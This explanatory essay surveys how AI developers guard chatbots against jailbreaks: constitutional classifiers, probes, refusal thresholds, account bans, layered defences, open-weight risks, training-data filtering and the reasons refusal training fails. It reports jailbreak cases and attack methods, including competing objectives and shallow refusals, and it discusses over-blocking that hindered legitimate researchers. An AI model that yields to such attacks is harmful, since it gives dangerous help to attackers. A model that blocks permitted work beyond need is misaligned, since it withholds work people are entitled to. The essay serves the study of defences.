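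Something similar has happened in biology. In April 2026 Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs reflected public information, but later that year it said that Fable 5 could offer a malicious user more than that. It always makes sense to ask what a model adds, but analysts can no longer assume that the answer is "not much". Better defences could bring the marginal risk down again.

According to the argument from proportionate effort, developers put little effort into safeguards for early chatbots because those models were harmless. If developers did hold back, this explains the early failures, even if later models are dangerous. But the argument also implies that developers would give models with dangerous abilities strong safeguards, so every easy jailbreak of such a model is evidence against it.

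Better models do little to weaken the argument that safety is not a property of a model. A more capable model may be better at guessing a user's intent, but it can't inspect a phishing email's attachment if nobody has shown it the file, and a careful attacker will reveal less. The argument's example about biological weapons is more vulnerable. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were obtaining materials, working safely in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. A model that could coach a novice through the laboratory work would weaken that example, but not the one about phishing.

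The argument from obedience also applies to far more capable models. If such a model followed a jailbreaker's instructions, it would still be obeying him, and this would still be weak evidence of hostile aims. But the obedience would be much more dangerous, and a capable model with bad aims might have good reason to appear obedient. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, denies that outside controls are enough if an AI's own aims are bad. It also objects to waiting until a risk is closer or less speculative before preparing for it.

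## The case for layered defences that make jailbreaks costly

The leading developers concede that they can't prevent every jailbreak, and they aim to make the dangerous ones take a lot of resources to produce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, sets out the aim that any jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 should either be narrow or, if it is universal, take a great deal of resources to develop, and that monitoring should catch a successful attack soon enough to shut it down. Safes are rated on a similar principle. No safe is burglar-proof, so manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against somebody with good tools.

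Outside testers often start from the same premise. Amy Chang, who heads AI threat research at Cisco, told the Wall Street Journal that nobody can completely protect a model from a sufficiently persistent user, according to Digital Trends. Cisco benefits from that belief because it sells security products, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models, say the same.

Safeguards that sometimes fail may still do a lot of good if an attacker needs many answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) model this roughly in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper. The best attacker in their tests got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they suppose that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step of a complicated scientific process. The chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row is then 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent.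 They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that every step is equally hard and independent of the others. A real attacker who got stuck could try again or look the missing step up elsewhere, so the safeguards probably protect less than the model suggests.

### How to build a classifier

Refusal training is still one of the layers, and researchers are improving it. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to treat a disguised request like the plain one. The models resisted about 99 per cent of attacks from a program trained to attack them. But Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers are its strongest protections against the worst risks.

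Sharma and colleagues build a classifier from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that describe forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, for example, the forbidden list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medicines. The permitted list reduces over-refusal because the classifier also needs examples of harmless chemistry to learn where the boundary lies.

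A language model without refusal training then writes requests to match each rule, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software translates the examples into other languages, rewords them and disguises them with known jailbreaks, and a further model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors, then train a language model on all of this data to classify text as harmful or harmless. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules, generate fresh examples and train again. In their tests, bigger classifiers and more training data improved protection.

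Checking replies is harder because users expect to see an answer as the chatbot writes it. The classifier therefore estimates, after every token (a word or a piece of a word), the chance *p* that the finished reply will be harmful. At each token, training penalises the gap between *p* and *y*, which is 1 if the finished reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The service stops the reply if *p* rises above a set threshold. Because it can't undo that decision, the penalty shifts during training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far.

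Testers found that this design's separate classifiers for requests and replies missed attacks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two with one classifier that reads the reply together with the request behind it. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts. The new classifier cost 50 per cent more to run, which matters when a company has to run it on every conversation.

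So they put a much cheaper check in front of it. Called a linear probe, it is a simple formula that takes the numbers a model computes as it writes and turns them into a score for harm, at almost no extra cost. In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a full classifier. The system combines the two results as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

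On real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on every exchange.

A harmful reply and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent sentences, so ordinary training would teach the probe to rate those sentences as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, and almost none to those where its score was low. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't block a reply.

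### Where to set the threshold

Developers have to choose the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which leads to more complaints from users. A better classifier reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it.

Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic to Claude's website. It showed that a defence was possible, but nobody could sell a system that refused so much. For a later version, which covered chemical weapons, they tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a large collection of real conversations. The resulting system refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23.7 per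 cent to the cost of running the model. The 2026 system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic.

In a million requests, those rates come to 440,000, 3,800 and 500. The improvement is real but somewhat smaller than it looks, because the three systems did not guard against the same things. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the 2026 system without finding a jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to all eight target questions, so its low refusal rate didn't come from letting attacks through.

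An average also shows little about whose requests are refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins, so a classifier for chemical weapons will hardly ever block them. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent could mean that everyone loses one request in 2,000, or that a few toxicologists can't use the product for their work.

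### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that it believed were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups. It aims to block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, and high-risk ones, which include breaking into systems and writing working attacks. Security professionals do high-risk work every day, but Anthropic says it will keep blocking these requests until it can limit access to people it knows are legitimate. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, though it still blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. The last group covers plainly defensive work, like debugging and installing security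 updates, and Anthropic considers any blocks there mistakes.

Because of the margin, a harmful request that looks a little safer than it is will still be blocked. Somebody who finds a minor jailbreak may also get only as far as the margin, where the model's help is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 was of this minor kind, but it had a strong incentive to say so, because it was answering a government order over one of those jailbreaks at the time.

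Blocked requests go to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 for computer security in June and Claude Opus 5 for biology by August. This rerouting makes false alarms much less harmful, because a student with a harmless question about cells still gets a good answer, though not from the best model. Anthropic can therefore set a wider safety margin than it could if every false alarm ended in a refusal. But the weaker model must be safe enough to answer whatever the stronger one may not, and that will need checking again each time Anthropic replaces the weaker model with a better one.

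Anthropic says it blocked nearly all biology questions at launch so that it could release Fable 5 for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. Waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That is a fair point, although the company was also earning money in those weeks. In August it announced that it had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, these changes cut rerouted biology requests by about 85 per cent. People can now ask Fable 5 about their blood test results. It still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design to Opus 5, so biologists can't yet use it for professional research.

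### Watching, paying and patching

Reviewing use after the fact can catch what a classifier missed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, a user wanted help with a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research didn't set off an alarm at first, but Anthropic later noticed that the account came from a reselling service. In another case, Anthropic banned a group's accounts, and the group kept trying to regain access to Claude through services that retain no data. If attackers will go to some trouble to avoid leaving records, the records probably hinder them.

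Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from scams to biological misuse. The company says it used what it learned from each one to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one case involved Fable 5 or similarly capable models, and it concerned copying a model's abilities. This would fit with stronger safeguards deterring attackers, but Fable 5 had only been on sale since June, with a gap of more than two weeks, and a company can only report the misuse it has noticed.

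Developers also pay people to attack their own systems. For the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, offered up to $15,000 for each and paid out $95,000 in all. This finds weaknesses before criminals use them and gives some idea of how many hours a jailbreak takes, which the whole strategy depends on. The estimate may be too high for well-funded attackers, though. Sharma and colleagues point out that participants were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, and that they might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid to continue. An intelligence service can also pay more than $15,000. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to submit computer security jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

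Finding a jailbreak early is only useful if the developer can fix it. Because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, a new classifier protects every user at once. By the end of June, Anthropic had a classifier ready against the jailbreak that prompted that month's order. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports day and night, and says it will start on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

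Anthropic itself describes limits to patching. The June patch made the classifier flag more harmless coding and debugging requests, so each fix can get in the way of other users. Anthropic also says software flaws are generally easier to find and repair than jailbreaks. An engineer can delete the faulty line in a program, but retraining a classifier only gives it more examples of one trick, and it may miss the next.

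### Bans and the price of an account

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of bans. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 failed attempts to find a jailbreak, and each failure has a 1 per cent chance of getting the account banned. The chance that one account survives all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker who opens a new account after each ban will lose ten on average. So even a detector that misses 99 failures out of 100 makes it almost impossible to find a jailbreak from one account.

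Whether losing ten accounts stops an attacker depends on how hard they are to replace. If a new account takes $10 and 15 minutes, the bans add $100 and two and a half hours to the attack, which is a minor obstacle. If each account requires a verified identity that costs $1,000 to fake, the same detector adds $10,000 and ten chances of getting caught. The resellers and throwaway accounts in Anthropic's case studies suggest that many attackers pay closer to $10 than $1,000 per account.

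The attacker can also learn which attempts attract attention and avoid them. In the table, the number of failed attempts stays at 1,000 and only the chance of a ban changes.

| Chance of a ban per failure | Chance that one account survives | Accounts lost on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.1 |

If the detection rate falls tenfold, an attacker with a single account goes from near-certain failure to a better than one-in-three chance of success. Linking a person's accounts, as OpenAI tries to do, may therefore help more than a slightly more accurate classifier, because it stops the attacker from starting again with a clean record.

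The calculation in the last row of the table also applies to innocent people. If a security researcher sends 1,000 borderline but legitimate requests, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting her banned by mistake, she has about a 10 per cent chance of losing her account. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that from January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so they don't directly measure bans for jailbreaking. But a company banning people on this scale will make tens of thousands of mistakes, and many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal.

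### Layers that fail together

If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, only 1 attack in 1,000 will get past all three, provided their mistakes are independent.

But suppose that 50 of those 1,000 attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share. Each layer can still have a miss rate of 10 per cent when tested alone, yet about 50 attacks now get through rather than one. Once somebody works out what the 50 have in common, attackers will use that weakness every time. The developer therefore can't rely on a failure rate measured on old attacks to predict how the layers will do against someone who is looking for a weakness they share.

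In practice, adding layers makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed. Sharma and colleagues tested a random sample of the attempts from their bounty programme against different combinations of defences. About 14 per cent succeeded against a model with refusal training alone. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attempts that got past the input classifier. This is a good result, but the test reused existing attempts and did not search for new attacks that could beat all the layers together.

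Cunningham and colleagues checked more directly whether their layers make the same mistakes by comparing how different classifiers scored about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Two ordinary classifiers tended to rank the exchanges similarly, while the probe agreed less with the better of the two than they did with each other. Combining the probe with that classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers, even though the probe had learned from the same sort of examples. A developer therefore gets more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another of the same kind. Lower agreement still falls short of independence, however, and all of these classifiers inherit any gaps in the written rules.

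Layers can also share a fault unrelated to AI. During the 2025 bounty programme, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful replies, but a programming error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers operate separately from the model, but that describes how the system is built, and only testing can show whether the two also fail separately.

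### Legitimate users and vetted access

People who fight pathogens are among those who most need a model's knowledge of them. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' account of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hantaviruses are carried mainly by rodents and can kill people. Wrongly blocking a request may only irritate a student, but during an outbreak it could delay work that protects people's lives.

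OpenAI leaned the other way. According to The Decoder, its executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. The same investigation found that some users had obtained step-by-step guidance on biological weapons or poisons, and that OpenAI suspended their accounts afterwards. Neither company's choice was obviously foolish, but each ended up with a failure to explain.

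Anthropic's August post gives a general defence of broad blocking, though it doesn't discuss the CDC. The company says it knew that blocking would frustrate legitimate biologists, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also argues that the line between legitimate and dangerous work is hard to draw. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. These are good reasons for caution, but they are also reasons to think the blocked work is valuable, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of it has been lost.

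Anthropic's longer-term answer is to vary access according to who the user is. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field access to several Claude models with looser restrictions on biology. Vetting gives Anthropic some information about who is asking, which a classifier does not provide. If the CDC's researchers can prove who they are, Anthropic can help them without giving everyone the same access, and it can be stricter with users it hasn't vetted.

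Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer, argues that companies should go further and limit a broader range of biology to approved users, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. This defence would depend heavily on the approval process. It would also be hardest on students and small laboratories, because they have the fewest credentials.

Credentials can mislead, too. In one case that Tom's Hardware describes, somebody asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that involved making the chikungunya virus more virulent. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but Anthropic found that they planned to do the work at a military facility. A vetting scheme that only checked whether the applicants were real scientists might well have given them access.

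## The case that protection must come from outside the model

Classifiers, bans and vetting protect only the service that uses them. Someone Claude turns away can try Grok, Gemini or a downloaded model. On this view, a company can make its own product very hard to misuse without making the public much safer, because an attacker will use the least protected model that is good enough for his purpose. People who accept this want more of the protection to come from measures that work whichever model he picks, such as screening DNA orders.

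### The cheapest model that will do

The argument fits in a short formula. Let *a* be the ability an attacker needs, and *c*(*m*) the cost of breaking a model *m*. Then

attacker's cost = the lowest *c*(*m*) among all available models *m* with an ability of at least *a*.

FAR.AI's tests of four leading models in July 2026 give some idea of what a jailbreak costs. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker using FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, or for $24 if he only wanted help with computer attacks. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

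Suppose an attacker wants help with a routine computer attack, and all four models know enough to give it. He would pay $24 to break Grok, even if Anthropic made Fable 5 a thousand times as expensive to break. If xAI fixed Grok, he would switch to Gemini and pay less than $300.

Suppose he wants to get into a system so well protected that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could help him. Grok's price then no longer matters, and his cost rises to $14,000 or more. Anthropic and OpenAI can push it higher, provided both improve their safeguards.

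FAR.AI measured how hard the models were to break, not which attacks they could carry out, so these two cases are hypothetical. But real tasks do differ this much in the ability they require. A scam email takes very little, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed at the hardest levels of a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government bodies that test AI models, put it significantly below the newest frontier models. An attacker who needed the skill to pass the hardest levels of the Chrome test would have had to break a closed model.

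Strong safeguards on the best models mainly protect people against things that only those models can do. They do little to prevent scams, and they offer less protection against other harms as weaker models catch up.

The formula leaves out the effort of searching for a weakly guarded model. FAR.AI describes this search as a race, in which the attacker may find such a model or may first give up, settle for something less severe or attract the attention of a company's security staff. The search is getting easier, since at least one platform has passed refused requests on to other models. An attack can also take less effort than the formula implies, because an attacker can divide up a task and take only the harmless parts to the well-guarded model.

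### When anyone can download the model

With an open-weight model, *c*(*m*) is usually very low, since a user who runs it himself can avoid classifiers and bans and train away the refusals. The developer can't raise it later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this loss of control as permanent. Once one person has removed the safeguards, he can share the altered copy, and the next attacker only has to download it. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can't recall the copies.

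Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's own testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers soon got past its refusals. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 didn't refuse to develop attacks on software or carry out offensive operations.

A model's size provides some protection. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far too big for a home computer, so most attackers would have to rent powerful machines or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could watch for misuse and close accounts, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

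An attacker doesn't need much money. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open-weight models can still be worth releasing. AISI points out that users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to special tasks and rely on them not to change. Some of AISI's safety research also requires access to a model's weights. A government that banned such models would lose these benefits and couldn't stop people from downloading models published abroad.

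### What Mindgard found in Kimi

In July 2026 Mindgard, an AI security testing firm, jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. It got them to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that Kimi, once jailbroken, volunteered advice on other harmful topics and became "inventive and creative". Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run programs on the computers behind it and reach the internet from there.

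Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming results. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, Mindgard also did not establish whether the advice on weapons and assassinations would work. The finding is still good evidence that Kimi's safeguards failed, though it does little to show that the failure would help a murderer.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC approached Moonshot in September. Moonshot then said it welcomed outside scrutiny and was conducting an internal review. It told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. Both companies may be right, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply with a good jailbreak.

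A faster reply might not have helped much. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, the day Mindgard first wrote. A later fix could protect people who used Kimi through Moonshot's service, but it wouldn't change the copies people had downloaded. Anyone able to train the refusals out of a downloaded copy didn't need Mindgard's jailbreak.

### How long the open models take to catch up

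Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI reached a similar figure for computer security. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulations because it has fewer of them. The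 simulations also lack active defenders, so they don't show how these models would do against a well-protected company.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in computer security at 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But the post warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that may serve a degraded version.

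A steady average could hide an occasional big jump. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in cyber ability it had seen. It warns that it can't predict from its estimate of the lag whether open-weight models will match them.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, puts it only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. Anthropic had announced Mythos 5 about five months earlier, in June. On a different test, in results that ITHome reproduces, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 42.4, so the best closed model of September was still well ahead. Moonshot published these figures to promote its model.

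### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The main technical reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. If a model was never trained on a subject, an attacker would have to train it on that subject, which takes more data, money and expertise than undoing its refusals.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after the main training, and the filtering did no noticeable harm to unrelated abilities.

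The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody gave it to them, for example through a search tool. This is a serious gap because an attacker can easily connect a downloaded model to the web. But he would have to find the right documents, and he would lose some of the benefit of a chatbot that tells him things he hadn't thought to ask about.

The result may not hold for the models that matter most. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 400 times as large as the ones in the experiment, and a very capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

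Filtering is harder in computer security, because breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot still removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws.

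| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Nobody has checked these figures independently. If they are right, the upgrade from K3 would have added about 57 percentage points without the cuts, which removed fewer than 10. The released model was still more than twice as successful as its predecessor.

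This isn't a fair test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*, which filters training text from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a lot of further training, so the cuts probably didn't affect what K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering all of the training text might achieve more. But it would be more expensive, since the developer would have to train a new model from scratch, and it might weaken the coding ability that Moonshot advertises.

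Even if Moonshot had removed all hacking skill from K3.1 Pro, an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored slightly higher than the model Moonshot released. Filtering one model makes an attack harder only if no other available model has the ability the attacker needs. Filtering therefore works best on abilities that no open-weight model has yet, and it works only if all the leading developers of open-weight models do it.

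### Defences in society

A model can give an attacker instructions or a program, but he still has to obtain materials, get into a computer system or infect people. Defences at these later stages work the same way whether he used Claude, Kimi or a textbook.

In **DNA synthesis screening**, companies that sell custom DNA compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. This could stop somebody who has good instructions for making a pathogen but no sample of it. It wouldn't stop somebody who already has a sample. Attackers can also look for a supplier with weak screening or none, just as they look for the weakest model. Many large suppliers screen their orders, but in 2025 screening was still largely voluntary in the United States and Britain.

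AI may also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. In an interview on 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange discusses an experiment in which scientists used a model trained on genetic code to design new viruses. They made some of them, and quite a lot were viable. These viruses infect bacteria rather than people, but a list of known threats is less useful for detecting a sequence that has never existed before.

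Faster software patching removes the flaws that many cyberattacks depend on. Once a hospital has patched a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it there, whichever model they used to find it. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. According to AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

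Installing patches often takes longer than writing them, particularly on old equipment that a hospital or factory can't easily switch off. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that delay installing it may be in more danger than before. And patching doesn't stop scams that work by fooling people.

**Disease surveillance** means testing patients, travellers or sewage for signs of a new infection. It gives health officials more time to respond to an attack, though it can't prevent one. If cases double every four days, officials who notice an outbreak 12 days earlier have an eighth as many cases to deal with. Surveillance also catches natural outbreaks, so the money is well spent even if nobody uses a chatbot to make a weapon.

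In the United States, some of this protection was weakening in 2026. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had scaled back some oversight and biodefence funding, and that key federal posts were empty. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that year that biological weapons worried him most, partly because they are so hard to defend against. If he is right, society needs these defences badly but shouldn't expect them to make up for poor safeguards on the models.

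Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI. Woodward doubts that international regulation will keep pace with the technology. The threat of prison probably deters many ordinary criminals, but it is less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service or someone prepared to die. The police will also find fewer records if the attacker ran the model on his own machine.

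### What a few months are worth

Suppose an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in six months. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would then delay attackers by six months at most. Supporters of safeguards can accept this and reply that six months is useful if people spend it preparing. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", in which defenders can work with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

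The value of the delay depends on how quickly a defence can be ready. If attackers are about six months behind, a software company that needs two months to find and repair its flaws would finish with four months to spare. A hospital that needs nine months to install the repairs would be exposed for three, or for five if the lag were only four months. A national network for testing sewage could take years to build. The delays don't add up over successive models, because attackers stay about six months behind. So the delay helps most with defences that people can renew quickly, such as patches, and much less with those that take years.

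Defenders may not get the full six months. The delay ends once any available model with the needed ability is cheap to break, even if its weights can't be downloaded. If Grok or Gemini reaches that ability before the open-weight models do, an attacker can break that model for FAR.AI's figure of $58 or $300 instead of waiting, so Anthropic's safeguards give defenders less time when xAI's are weak.

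FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards to deal with this. It defines a set of attacks that every frontier model should withstand, and it relies only on defences that some developers already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it in public contracts. The standard can't make a published model safe again, but if the weaker closed models met it, defenders would have a better chance of getting the full four to seven months.

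## How hard safeguards are to break

Refusal training is the oldest safeguard on chatbots, and researchers understand fairly well why it fails. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced the failures to two causes they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Why refusal training fails

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a user can write a message in which refusing would mean disobeying a string of harmless-looking instructions. The model may then answer, because its training rewarded following instructions as well as refusing harmful requests. DAN worked partly in this way, by giving the model a dense set of instructions for playing a character.

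Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the instructions in one of their attacks, so that the model could obey them and still refuse. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave no forbidden answers in that test. The original attack apparently worked because its instructions conflicted with refusing, and not just because the message was strange.

Mismatched generalisation is a gap between what a model can understand and what its refusal training covered. A model learns languages, formats and styles from an enormous amount of text, while refusal training uses far fewer examples. The model can therefore understand some requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse, and it answers them.

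The attacks that Wei and colleagues built on these two ideas worked on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests they tried against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They worked on all 32 requests taken from the companies' own red-teaming, the kind the companies had trained the models to refuse. An attack counted as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was wrong. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than its predecessor. That may well have been true for ordinary users, but the safeguards did little to stop somebody who understood the two weaknesses.

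Wei and colleagues didn't expect bigger models to solve the problem. A bigger model still has competing objectives, because they come from what developers train it to do. It may also understand more kinds of message that its refusal training doesn't cover. The researchers concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because attackers can otherwise use abilities that the model has and the safeguards lack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers newer support for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model had learned to resist individually.

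Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) later found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, which helps to explain why refusals are so fragile once an attack begins to work. They tested small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, on 330 harmful requests. The trained version of Llama 2 opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time.

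The version of Llama 2 without refusal training gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the requests. Starting each of its replies with a short phrase of refusal cut that share to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase. Gemma's share fell from 85 per cent to between 1 and 14 per cent. The added phrases made models without refusal training look almost as safe as models with it.

To see where training had changed a model, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained versions token by token as each read the same harmful answer. The difference at each position is

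*D* = sum over all tokens *t* of *p*(*t*) × log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the chances that the trained and untrained models would write token *t* next. *D* is zero if the two models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a reply had got past its opening without a refusal, the trained model behaved much like the untrained one. Its chance of giving a harmful answer rose quickly from near zero to over 50 per cent.

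Ordinary training makes this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example replies rarely start helping with a crime and then stop, so the model gets few examples of how to recover from a bad start. When developers instead let the model write its own replies and score them, it soon learns to refuse from the first word, so training rarely penalizes the later parts of a harmful answer.

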